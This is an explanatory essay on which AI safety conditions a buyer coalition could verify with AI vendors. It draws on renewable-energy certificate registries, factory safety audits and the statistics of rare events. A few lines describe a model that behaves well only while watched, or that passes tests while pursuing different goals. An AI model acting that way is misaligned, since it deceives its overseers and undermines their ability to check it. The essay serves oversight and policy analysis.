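# Which AI safety conditions can a coalition of buyers verify?

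## What it takes to verify a condition on a supplier

Large customers often set conditions, beyond quality and price, that a supplier must meet to win or keep their business. For example, a clothing retailer may buy only from factories with working fire exits, and a bank may require its data centres to run on renewable power. Customers who agree to set the same conditions on their suppliers form a buyer coalition, which gives them influence that few of them would have alone.

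Buyers of artificial intelligence could also form a coalition. Their suppliers are vendors, the companies that train frontier AI models and sell access to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Suppose a coalition sets such a vendor two conditions, "all your electricity is renewable" and "your model is aligned". Both are easy to write into a contract and sign, but verifying them takes very different evidence.

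To verify the condition on electricity, the coalition needs meter readings of the vendor's use over the year, and records showing that wind, solar or hydro plants fed the same amount into the grid and that nobody else has claimed it. An accountant who knows nothing about AI could check these. For the condition on the model, the vendor can provide test results, a description of the training and the opinion of its own staff. An expert could study all of this for months and still be unable to confirm that the model meets the condition.

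A model is aligned if it pursues the goals that the people responsible for it intend, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Alignment concerns why a model acts as it does, so a model that behaves well only while someone is watching is not aligned. Catastrophic risk is the chance that a model causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a long power grid failure, either through its own actions or by helping someone do harm, such as an attacker designing a pathogen.

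### What a buyer can find out

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, such as the colour of a coat, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, where a patient who recovers still doesn't know whether the organ was diseased.

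AI services have all three kinds of quality. A customer can see a model's price and rough speed before signing, and learns within weeks whether it works with the company's other software. The correctness of its answers is often a credence quality. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, mention fluent answers with invented citations and programs that fail only in rare cases. They point out that a user who does discover the mistake may have already acted on it.

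Someone other than the buyer may still be able to check a credence quality. A pathologist can examine the appendix, and a laboratory can test food for pesticides. In *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen*, a study of why food labels do or do not deserve trust, Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003) argue that this chance of exposure gives a seller's own promise some value. A food company that has spent heavily on advertising the purity of its food would lose that investment if a consumer group or a competitor found residues, so buyers can infer that it would not take the risk lightly.

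Some attributes are harder to verify because neither the buyer nor any outside body can check them on the finished product. Jahn and colleagues call these Potemkin attributes, a term they take from Tietzel and Weber (1991) that refers to the sham villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Their examples include organic farming, the region a food comes from and the way an animal lived. These are facts about a process, and laboratory tests of the product can't detect them. Sellers can therefore lie at almost no risk, and honest sellers, who have higher costs, can't set themselves apart. Brundage and colleagues expect the same adverse selection among AI vendors as long as outsiders can't check their claims, because a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less.

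Jahn and colleagues propose inspecting the process at every stage of the supply chain. Renewable electricity has to be verified the same way, because current from a wind farm is identical at the socket to current from a coal plant. Verification therefore depends on records kept where the power enters the grid (in practice, on energy certificates).

Inspection along the supply chain can also fail. In the German nitrofen scandal, a supplier stored organic grain in a warehouse contaminated with a pesticide, and the certifying company did not notice. A laboratory test could have found the pesticide, but the inspectors had certified how the grain was farmed, so the certificate did not protect against contamination in storage. Jahn and colleagues add that the label is itself a Potemkin good for shoppers, because they can't judge the quality of the inspection any more than the quality of the farming.

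An inspector cannot verify that a model is aligned just by watching its training. Alignment resembles a Potemkin attribute, such as whether wheat is organic, because good answers do not reveal it. But wheat is organic *because* of how the farmer grew it, so an inspector who confirms the growing method has confirmed the claim. No training method makes a model aligned by definition. An inspector could confirm that a vendor followed its published procedure, but whether that procedure produces an aligned model is a separate scientific question.

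### What a buyer can prove

A buyer may know that a supplier has broken a condition and still be unable to enforce it. The theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s on, distinguishes what the parties to a contract can observe from what they could prove to a court or an arbitrator. Economists call the provable facts "verifiable".

A customer and a vendor may both notice that an update has made a model careless about the limits the customer's engineers set for it, and the contract may still give the customer nothing. "Careless" has no agreed measure, the behaviour comes and goes, and each side can hire an expert to argue its case. A clause that makes payment depend on such a fact is nearly useless, and parties who foresee this tend to leave it out. Hart and his co-authors therefore asked who should hold the right to decide whatever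 the contract leaves open. One such right is the right to refuse to trade and go elsewhere. A customer who has kept that right can act on what it observes without having to convince an arbitrator.

A single company can stop buying from a supplier on its engineers' hunch. Thirty companies that have promised to act together need grounds that all of them will accept, and most of them will not have seen the supplier's behaviour themselves, so a coalition needs evidence closer to what an arbitrator would want. For a condition on renewable electricity, meter readings and registry entries provide that evidence.

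### When the seller does not know either

The usual theory of credence qualities assumes that someone in the transaction knows the truth. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define credence goods as those for which an expert seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs. A mechanic who has inspected a car, for example, can use what he found honestly or exploit it. The problem is to get him to disclose what he found or act on it honestly.

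Georgiev, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built an experimental market in which participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could delegate the job to one of ten AI systems. Under some conditions, they could view part or all of the quality information on each system before choosing. Disclosure is a natural remedy in this market because a supplier can test its system on reviews of known origin and publish how well it detects fake ones.

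The model of Zhang and colleagues belongs to this case as well, and it is worth following because it identifies what a coalition could add. Two firms compete for users, and each decides whether to offer a low-quality or a high-quality AI model. The better model makes fewer errors, a gain worth *v* to each user. It is also slower, which costs each user *ℓ*, and it costs the firm more: an extra *c* per user, plus a fixed sum *F* to build. A firm with the better model can buy certification of intensity *x*, at a cost of *kx²*/2. The certificate is always truthful, but only some users can make sense of it, a fraction

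λ(*x*) = λ₀ + ρ*x*,

where λ₀ is the share who would understand the quality difference anyway and ρ is how much each unit of certification adds. Users who cannot read the certificate notice only that the better model is slow. Averaged over everyone, its advantage in the eyes of the market is

Δ(*x*) = λ(*x*)*v* − *ℓ*.

For example, if fewer errors are worth $10 to a user, the delay costs $2, and one user in five understands the certificate, then Δ = 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0. On average, users see no difference in value between the two products, although the better one leaves every user $8 better off before any difference in price.

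A firm will be the first to build the better model only if *F* is below a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues call *F_H*. This threshold is the operating profit the firm would earn as the only high-quality seller, after paying for certification, minus what it earns when both firms sell the cheap version. It rises with λ₀, ρ and *v*, and falls as the better model becomes slower or more expensive to run, or as certification becomes more expensive. There can be a range of fixed costs in which neither firm finds the better model worth building, whatever its rival does, although society would be better off if one of them built it. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. It arises because the gain *v* raises demand only among users who understand the certificate, while everyone who uses the better model benefits from it.

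A coalition that hires experts to read certificates for all its members raises λ, and a large enough rise could lift a market out of the trap. But the result assumes that each firm knows the quality of what it sells, because it chooses that quality, and that certification is truthful. "Quality" in the model means reliability, chiefly fewer errors and fewer invented facts. The paper covers only the case in which the seller knows the quality but has trouble being believed, so it does not cover a quality that the seller is itself unsure of.

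Alignment and catastrophic risk are, at least in part, qualities of that second sort. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why a vendor's internal testing tends to fall short. First, as in other industries, the company wants to release the product, and its safety staff may feel pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Second, vendors can only partly understand and anticipate the risks of what they build, especially with the most capable systems, which are new to their makers too. As evidence that outsiders can help, they cite pre-release tests in which government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that vendors then fixed. Presumably the vendors had missed those problems or underestimated them. But we can learn little from these cases about flaws that no current test finds.

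Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that if sellers can make checkable claims about quality, buyers will take silence as bad news. The best sellers then disclose their quality, the next best follow so that they aren't grouped with the rest, and eventually nearly everyone discloses. The argument applies only if sellers know their own quality. When a vendor might be silent because it doesn't know, buyers can infer much less from its silence.

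*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) analyses a seller who does not know the quality of an asset but can pay to test it, choosing both the test and whether to reveal the result. It concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass, which would also cut wasteful spending on tests. A coalition might play a similar role by insisting on a harder test than vendors would choose themselves. That helps where an informative test can be bought, but it is doubtful that anyone can sell such a test for alignment today.

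A vendor may also sign "our model is aligned" in good faith and be wrong. Penalties for lying will not make such mistakes less likely, and they may even give the vendor a reason not to examine its model too closely.

Vendors know some things their customers do not, such as which tests they ran before a release and what the tests showed, who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and whether managers overruled a safety team. On these points a vendor is in the same position as the mechanic, and the ordinary remedies apply. But neither vendors nor customers know whether certain other claims are true, and unfortunately these include the ones a coalition would care about most.

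### Four requirements

To have any effect, a condition on a supplier must be defined, measurable, checkable by an outsider, and tied to a consequence.

To verify a condition such as "All your electricity is renewable", the parties first have to agree which sources count and whether supply must match use over a year or hour by hour. They can then measure compliance in megawatt-hours, which meters already record, and an outsider can compare the vendor's records with those of the grid. If the renewable supply falls short, the contract can provide for a lower price or an exit, and an arbitrator could establish the shortfall from documents.

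The condition "your model is aligned" is hard to verify from the first step, because the definition given above depends on what "the people responsible" intend, and a vendor, its customers and the public may intend different things. A contract could name one of them, but the vendor would still be making a promise about situations that have not yet come up, with no unit for measuring whether it was kept. Tests measure behaviour, and models with different goals can behave the same way on a test. A condition on catastrophic risk is easier to state, since a probability is a number, but a coalition would struggle to say how anyone should estimate it.

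The outsider's check needs more care because people use the word "audit" for several activities, which Brundage and colleagues distinguish. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation is measuring or characterising a model, or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. An outsider with generous access can evaluate a model at length but cannot verify the claim "your model is aligned", because no result now available would establish it. More access improves the evaluation but does not make the claim verifiable.

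A lawyer can attach a consequence to any clause, but only visible harm would trigger the one in the alignment clause. The parties could then spend years arguing over whether the model had the wrong goals, the customer gave it bad instructions, or somebody misused it.

The coalition could set a narrower condition that requires the vendor to run named tests before each release and an outside evaluator, with a specified level of access, to confirm that it did. This condition concerns events, so the vendor knows whether it has been met, records can show it, and an arbitrator could rule on it. A vendor could still meet the condition while selling a misaligned model, and how likely that is depends on how much the named tests can reveal.

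## How renewable electricity and factory conditions are checked

Companies have set conditions on their suppliers' electricity and factories for more than twenty years, and their experience shows which parts of these conditions an outsider can check. Registries count renewable electricity reliably, although buyers still disagree about what the count proves. Factory inspection has a worse record. In 2012 a factory in Karachi received a certificate covering health and safety about three weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people. But a programme that began in Bangladesh the following year got factories to repair most of the hazards its engineers found.

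### From the meter to the claim

Nobody can trace electricity across the grid, so regulators track certificates instead. An energy attribute certificate is an electronic record that a particular plant generated one megawatt-hour (the energy that a thousand one-kilowatt heaters use in an hour) in a particular month. Whoever owns the certificate has the right to claim that energy. Registries issue the certificates, record who owns them and take them out of circulation once somebody uses them. According to the *Status and Trends Report on U.S. Energy Attribute Tracking Systems* (2025), which consultants prepared for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Texas launched the first American registry in 2001 and nine now cover the whole country.

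WREGIS is the registry for the western grid. Its rulebook, WECC's *WREGIS Operating Rules* (2022), makes one MWh traceable from a wind farm to an AI vendor's claim.

The wind farm's owner first registers the plant, giving its fuel, location, starting date and capacity. Registry staff check these details against documents and may visit the site. The owner must confirm or update them every year, and the registry may stop issuing certificates to an owner who is more than 30 days late. Registration settles which plants count as renewable, so it meets the first of the four requirements for a condition, which is a definition.

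A meter then measures the output where the plant joins the grid. It must be revenue-quality, meaning accurate enough for billing, and the power the plant uses to run itself does not count.

Each month someone other than the owner, often the grid operator, reports the reading to the registry. Many grid operators also run the wholesale market and need accurate readings to settle payments, because an inflated one would make someone else pay the wind farm for power it never delivered. Owners may report output themselves only for installations of up to 360 kilowatts on a customer's own site. The registry's software also compares every report with an engineering estimate of what the plant could produce. For example, a 2-megawatt wind farm cannot generate more than 1,440 MWh in a 30-day month. If 1,600 MWh is reported, the registry issues no certificates until its staff have investigated. An outsider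 can therefore check the condition without relying on the seller for the data.

The registry creates exactly one certificate for each MWh, with its own serial number, and places it in the owner's account. The owner can sell it to a broker, who can sell it on to the vendor. The registry records the change of owner but doesn't handle the payment. The vendor then cancels the certificate by moving it to a retirement account and stating the purpose, so that nobody can trade it again. WECC's *WREGIS Fee Matrix* (2024) sets a charge of $0.004 per certificate for each of these operations. A data centre that draws 114 megawatts all year uses about a million MWh, and retiring certificates for all of it would cost $4,000 in registry fees.

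The fourth requirement, a consequence for violations, is only partly in place. The registry can penalise a plant owner who submits false data, but its rules don't oblige a customer to buy enough certificates. A coalition has to add that obligation to its own contract. The coalition would have good evidence for enforcing it, because an accountant can compare the vendor's electricity bills with the serial numbers of the certificates the vendor has retired.

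### Why selling a megawatt-hour twice is difficult

To sell the same MWh twice, a seller would need two certificates for it. No single registry will issue both, so the seller would have to register the plant with two registries, and two of the nine American registries accept plants from anywhere in North America. To prevent this, every registry requires plants to register with only one registry and report all their output there. Each registry also publishes a list of its plants, which the others can search.

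Honest mistakes could also create surplus certificates. If a meter reading turns out to be too high after the plant's owner has sold the certificates, buyers keep them, and WREGIS issues fewer certificates for the plant's later output until the totals agree.

Most of the remaining double counting happens outside the registries. A company with solar panels on its roof may sell the certificates and still advertise its solar power. The EPA therefore tells companies to retire a certificate before making any claim about it. Households and small firms rarely have registry accounts, so their electricity supplier retires certificates for them in bulk. An auditor still has to check that the supplier retired enough certificates to cover the "green" contracts it sold.

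A less obvious kind of double counting comes from customers who buy no certificates at all. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards are among the most widely used for corporate emissions accounting, calls emissions from purchased electricity and heat "Scope 2". Companies report them in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's consumption by the average emissions of its local grid. Under the market-based method, a company that uses *C* MWh and holds certificates for *K* of them reports

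*E* = *K* × *e* + (*C* − *K*) × *r*,

where *e* is the emission rate of the plants behind the certificates, usually zero, and *r* is the residual rate, the average for the grid after removing all the power that certificate holders have claimed.

Suppose a grid supplies 100 MWh, of which 60 come from hydroelectric plants with no emissions and 40 from coal plants that emit one tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh. One company uses 30 MWh, buys 30 hydro certificates and reports zero emissions. The other customers use 70 MWh and should report all 40 tonnes, a residual rate of 0.57 tonnes per MWh. If they use the grid average of 0.4 instead, they report only 28 tonnes, and nobody reports the other 12.

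The gap between a country's average and residual emission rates can be very large where the country exports most of its certificates. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025) give Norway's average rate for 2022 as 7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and its residual rate as 502 grams. They say companies often use the average because no residual figure is available. A buyer can therefore be sure that nobody else holds its certificate without knowing whether neighbours who use the average rate are counting the same clean power.

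### What a certificate does not prove

The same paper separates double counting from two problems that people often confuse with it. One is deliverability. Under the current rules, a German company can buy certificates from a Norwegian hydroelectric plant whose power could never reach it, and a company can claim to run on solar power at night. The other is additionality, which means that the purchase caused renewable generation that would not otherwise have happened. Many Norwegian plants are decades older than the certificate market, so a buyer's payment cannot have caused anyone to build them.

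These problems need separate solutions. A company could buy certificates from an old wind farm on its own grid, matched to the hours when it used the power. Those certificates would meet a strict test of deliverability without increasing the amount of wind power.

In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2022), Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues estimated how much this matters for 115 companies. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses corporate targets against the Paris Agreement, had approved the companies' climate targets. Between 2015 and 2019 the companies together reported a 31 per cent cut in emissions from purchased energy. They seemed well ahead of the SBTi's minimum for a target in line with 1.5°C of warming, which is 4.2 per cent a year, or about 17 per cent over the period.

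However, 89 per cent of the companies used certificates, and two-thirds of the reported cut came from certificates that had probably caused no new generation. Without those, the cut was closer to 10 per cent. Most of that came from cleaner grids, and the companies' growing electricity use offset part of the gain. According to Bloomberg News' *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*, the study also projected that 42 per cent of companies' pledged Scope 2 cuts would not be real unless the accounting changed.

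The study made an exception for power purchase agreements, in which a company commits to buying the output of a named plant for ten years or more. A developer can use such a contract to secure a bank loan. Ordinary certificates are usually too cheap, and their prices too unpredictable, to justify building a plant.

The 10 per cent is also an estimate, based on earlier research into certificate prices and investment and on the assumption that only certificates backed by a long-term contract are effective. That assumption is reasonable on average but will be wrong for some purchases. The SBTi did not change its position in response to the study. *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022), which the SBTi published a day after the study, points out that its approach follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's guidance.

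Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the market-based emissions of 206 companies under three stricter rules for certificates, which had to come from a nearby plant, from a fairly new plant and through a power purchase agreement. With all three applied, the companies' combined reported cut in emissions fell from 21 to 17 per cent, and the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28 to 50 per cent. A few companies looked better because they had been replacing doubtful certificates with ones that meet the stricter rules. The choice of rule therefore changes which companies pass, even though the meter readings are the same.

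Additionality is harder to check than output because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander suggest an investment test, in which an analyst models a project's finances to see whether it would have been viable without income from certificates. The result depends on the analyst's assumptions about interest rates and power prices, and the developer supplies many of the figures. A coalition can verify that a vendor retired a certificate for every MWh it used. Most of its members presumably wanted to know whether those purchases reduced emissions, which the coalition can only infer from an economic model.

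### The dispute over hourly matching

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has been revising its Scope 2 rules since 2022. The main proposal would replace annual matching with hourly matching for large organisations. The law firm Linklaters explains in *GHG Protocol consults on changes to scope 2 emissions reporting* that a certificate would count only if the plant generated the power in the same hour the company used it.

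Annual and hourly counts of renewable electricity can differ widely. If a data centre uses 1 MWh every hour and a solar farm produces 3 MWh in each of eight daylight hours, both total 24 MWh a day. The data centre is then 100 per cent renewable on an annual count, but only 33 per cent on an hourly count, because solar power covers 8 of the 24 MWh it uses.

The proposal also required that the power could plausibly reach the customer. It exempted smaller organisations from hourly matching, allowed estimated load profiles where hourly data were missing and included a clause to protect existing contracts. The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses.

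Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22 per cent of all respondents and 12 per cent of businesses strongly supported hourly matching. Opponents most often feared that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy. They also objected to the work of managing and auditing hourly data, or wanted the method to be optional. Part of the disagreement was about the purpose of the market-based figure. Many respondents regarded it as a record of what a company bought, with no need for a physical link to what it consumed. Others wanted it to track when and where the company used power, and some would have counted only newer plants.

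In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked its technical working group to develop several market-based reporting approaches that reflect these different views. The rules will now be part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. The Protocol expects to hold another public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish the standard in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

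Some of the shift to hourly tracking is happening anyway. The Science Based Targets initiative has made hourly matching optional for now, but Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that the initiative's new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable output hour by hour. Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour, using certificates that record when the energy was generated, according to Stauffer (2026) in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

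A buyer coalition can write hourly matching, or a minimum share of power purchase agreements, into its own contracts without waiting until 2028. It would have to choose a definition, because "100 per cent renewable" still has no single accepted meaning after two decades of good measurement.

### What an inspector can see in a factory

A factory audit for a clothing brand usually lasts a day or a few days. The inspector walks through the building, tries the exits, checks the wiring and fire extinguishers, compares wage records with time sheets, and interviews some workers. Anyone who looks can see a blocked staircase or a bare cable. The wage records are a different kind of evidence because the factory's own managers wrote them.

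Some factories keep a second set of books for inspectors. *Secrets, Lies, and Sweatshops*, a 2006 *BusinessWeek* investigation by Dexter Roberts and Pete Engardio, cited a compliance manager at a multinational who had caught 46 per cent of Chinese suppliers submitting false payroll records, and 75 per cent four years later. This is one manager's experience, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Even so, the figures suggest that payroll records that look correct are weak evidence that workers received their wages.

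Coercion is even harder to detect, because the main evidence is what workers say, and workers under threat will say that all is well. In 2020 several auditing companies, including Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, said they would stop labour audits in Xinjiang, China, where state surveillance and control of access made honest interviews impossible, however long auditors spent in the factory.

Inspecting approved factories also may not protect the workers who make the goods, because suppliers sometimes move orders elsewhere without the buyer's permission. In *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (2021), Felipe Caro, Leonard Lane and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied more than 30,000 orders that a large supply chain company had placed with clothing factories. The factories had passed on 36 per cent of them to other workshops without permission. In November 2012 a fire at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh killed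 at least 112 workers. Walmart, whose clothes the factory had been making, said a supplier had moved the work there without its approval.

### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

Most of the hazards at Ali Enterprises, by contrast, were visible. The factory made clothes in Karachi, mainly for the German discount chain KiK. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified it under the labour standard SA8000, based on an inspection by a local partner. The standard covers nine areas, including child labour, pay, health and safety, and the factory's management system, so the certificate partly concerned procedures.

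On 11 September fire broke out. Locked exits and barred windows trapped the workers, and a wooden mezzanine burned and collapsed. A Pakistani court concluded in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, which RINA's defenders can fairly cite. The health and safety part of the certificate should still have covered the exits, because people need a way out of a burning building whatever caused the fire.

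The managers may have unlocked the doors for the inspection and locked them again afterwards, which takes minutes. They could not have done the same with window bars or a mezzanine, so the inspectors either missed these or did not treat them as reasons to refuse the certificate. Neither KiK nor RINA's head office could easily tell from the certificate how carefully the local partner had looked, which is the weakness that Jahn and colleagues described in food labels.

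Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Its owner had added upper floors without proper permission, and the factories had installed heavy machinery and generators on floors that could not bear them. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a programme run by European retailers. The initiative said afterwards that its audits did not cover the building's structure, though a buyer who read a satisfactory report could easily have assumed that they did.

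Cracks appeared in the building the day before the collapse, and an engineer who examined them judged it unsafe. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. Factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning, and some workers said managers had threatened to withhold their pay. The engineer had found the defect in time, but nobody with the power to close the factories acted on it.

### How much depends on the inspector

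Two teams auditing similar factories can report different violations. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill used the records of nearly 17,000 audits by one large auditing company to measure how the number of reported violations varied with the auditors, after adjusting for differences between the factories.

Teams with less training or experience recorded fewer violations. All-male teams also recorded fewer, perhaps because many garment workers are women and may speak more freely to a female inspector about harassment or forced overtime. The number also fell when a team member had audited the factory before, which could mean that familiarity makes inspectors lenient or that they stop noticing what they have already seen. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Similarly, in an experiment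 in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

The auditing company did not assign its teams at random, so some of these differences may come from which factories each team visited. The study also had no independent record of factory conditions, only what auditors wrote down. But the pattern is hard to explain unless many reports leave out violations that another team would have recorded. A buyer who receives a report listing few violations usually cannot tell whether the factory is safe or the inspector was inexperienced.

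Electricity meters have much less of this problem. Two revenue-quality meters on the same cable will agree closely, whoever installed them. For a factory, a coalition would have to specify the inspection team's training and make-up as well as what it should inspect.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing brands and trade unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It covered far less than SA8000. The Accord's inspectors were engineers who examined fire protection, electrical systems and building structure. They did not certify that a factory paid fair wages or was free of coercion.

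The engineers judged each building against a standard based on the national building code. To check the structure, they estimated the load on the columns and compared it with what the concrete could carry. By October 2014 they had inspected 1,106 factories and found hazards in every one, more than 80,000 in total. In 17 factories the structure was so weak that the Accord called for production to stop, and 110 others had to remove weight from their floors immediately. Many of these buildings had passed earlier audits for international brands.

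Each factory received a repair plan with deadlines, which the Accord published along with the inspection report. Engineers returned every few months to check whether the owner had made the repairs. Factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the initial inspections by 2018, when the first agreement ended, and more than 90 per cent by 2020. The programme eventually covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers.

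The percentage of hazards fixed counts a missing exit sign the same as an overloaded column. Factories removed lockable gates fairly quickly, while fire alarms and structural repairs were often years overdue. The figures also can't show how many deaths the repairs prevented, since large fires and collapses were already rare in any single factory. They do show that thousands of specific defects, which engineers had documented and then rechecked, no longer existed.

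The Accord also set consequences for both factories and brands. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the agreement, which happened to more than a hundred factories. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs and agree to commercial terms under which the suppliers could afford them. If a brand failed to do so, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and national courts would enforce the award.

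In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, so no tribunal ruled on whether a brand had done enough to help its suppliers pay for repairs. One of the brands agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories. The unions had strong evidence because the public inspection reports showed which repairs were overdue and by how long.

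### What the working checks have in common

Meters can record megawatt-hours, and a trained person can see cracks in a column, so both checks start from physical evidence. The checks that failed mostly relied on statements from people with a reason to hide the truth, such as payroll records or interviews with frightened workers. Ali Enterprises is an exception, because the bars on its windows were as visible as a cracked column and the weak point was the inspection itself.

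The parties must also agree on a threshold before anyone measures. One MWh earns one certificate, and a building code states how much load a column must carry, so an engineer can report a failure without arguing about what counts as one. The Scope 2 dispute lacks that agreement. Nobody doubts the meter readings, but the data centre in the earlier example is either 100 or 33 per cent renewable, depending on the accounting rule.

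A check has to be cheap enough to repeat. WREGIS charges less than half a cent each time it issues, transfers or retires a certificate, and the Accord's engineers could return to a factory every few months. A later team may also find what a careless inspector missed. An investment test for additionality costs far more, and a second analyst with different assumptions may reach a different answer.

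Finally, the thing under inspection should change slowly between checks, or else someone must measure it continuously. A column that is sound in March will almost certainly be sound in June unless the owner adds another floor, so a visit every few months is enough. Wind power varies from minute to minute, but a meter measures it continuously. No one monitors a fire door continuously, and it can be unlocked during an inspection and locked an hour later, so the Accord had factories remove the locks instead of relying on managers to leave the doors unlocked. A vendor can replace the model behind an AI service from one day to the next, so a test result may go out of date as quickly as a fire door inspection unless the coalition requires a new check with every release.

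## Why a low risk of catastrophe cannot be shown by a clean record

A coalition could set the condition "the vendor's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000". Nobody can measure that probability, so the coalition would have to infer it from other evidence. The obvious place to start is the vendors' record, which so far contains no catastrophe.

### How much a clean record proves

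Suppose every company has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the years are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The chance of *n* clean company-years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any *p* so high that a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

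Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without that complication can claim that the risk is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero.

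Five AI companies with four clean years each have 20 company-years between them. At 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only an annual risk above about 14 per cent (*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). But the condition applies to one vendor, and four clean years at a single company rule out only an annual risk above 53 per cent. Showing that the annual risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean company-years, which five companies would need 600 years to collect.

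The 14 per cent is an upper limit, and the risk may be far lower. But the record barely helps to distinguish between the values people argue about. The chance of twenty clean company-years is 98 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and 82 per cent if it is 1 in 100. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by only 55 to 45.

A breach is also hard to prove. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the vendor, but 1-in-1,000 events do sometimes happen. The coalition's penalty would also come too late to matter.

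### Why the years are not alike

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same from one trial to the next. That is roughly true for a surgeon who repeats much the same operation on different patients, but an AI vendor may replace its main model several times a year, usually with a more capable one that customers trust with more responsibility. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for its previous models.

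If each company's risk had doubled every year, the same 20 clean company-years would rule out only a risk above 57 per cent for the coming year, because most of the record would come from the early years, when the risk was lowest. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and a clean year from 2023 is much older than that.

The companies' records are not independent either, because the companies train similar models by similar methods. A flaw in one company's model may well be present in the others, so five clean records provide less than five times as much evidence as one.

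### What aircraft software taught engineers

Aviation had this problem decades earlier. The usual requirement for critical computers in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought this reasonable, because even if every aircraft met it, a fleet of 1,000 flying for 30 years would have about a 1-in-10 chance of such a failure. But they doubted that anyone could show in advance that a program met the requirement.

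They worked out what a tester should believe after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the tester started with no idea of the failure rate, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When the future period *t* is as long as the clean period already observed, *t*₀, this probability is one half. After four clean years, a vendor therefore has only an even chance of four more. A tester would have to observe a billion clean hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

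Starting with more confidence helps less than it seems to. In one example, a tester who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failing, must already be almost that confident before testing, so the test adds very little.

One could object to how Littlewood and Strigini represent having "no idea". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that different mathematical representations of ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the details are open to argument, but the gap between what testers can learn and what regulators require is several orders of magnitude.

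Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion with conventional statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. To see one failure, testers would wait on average 1.14 million years if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

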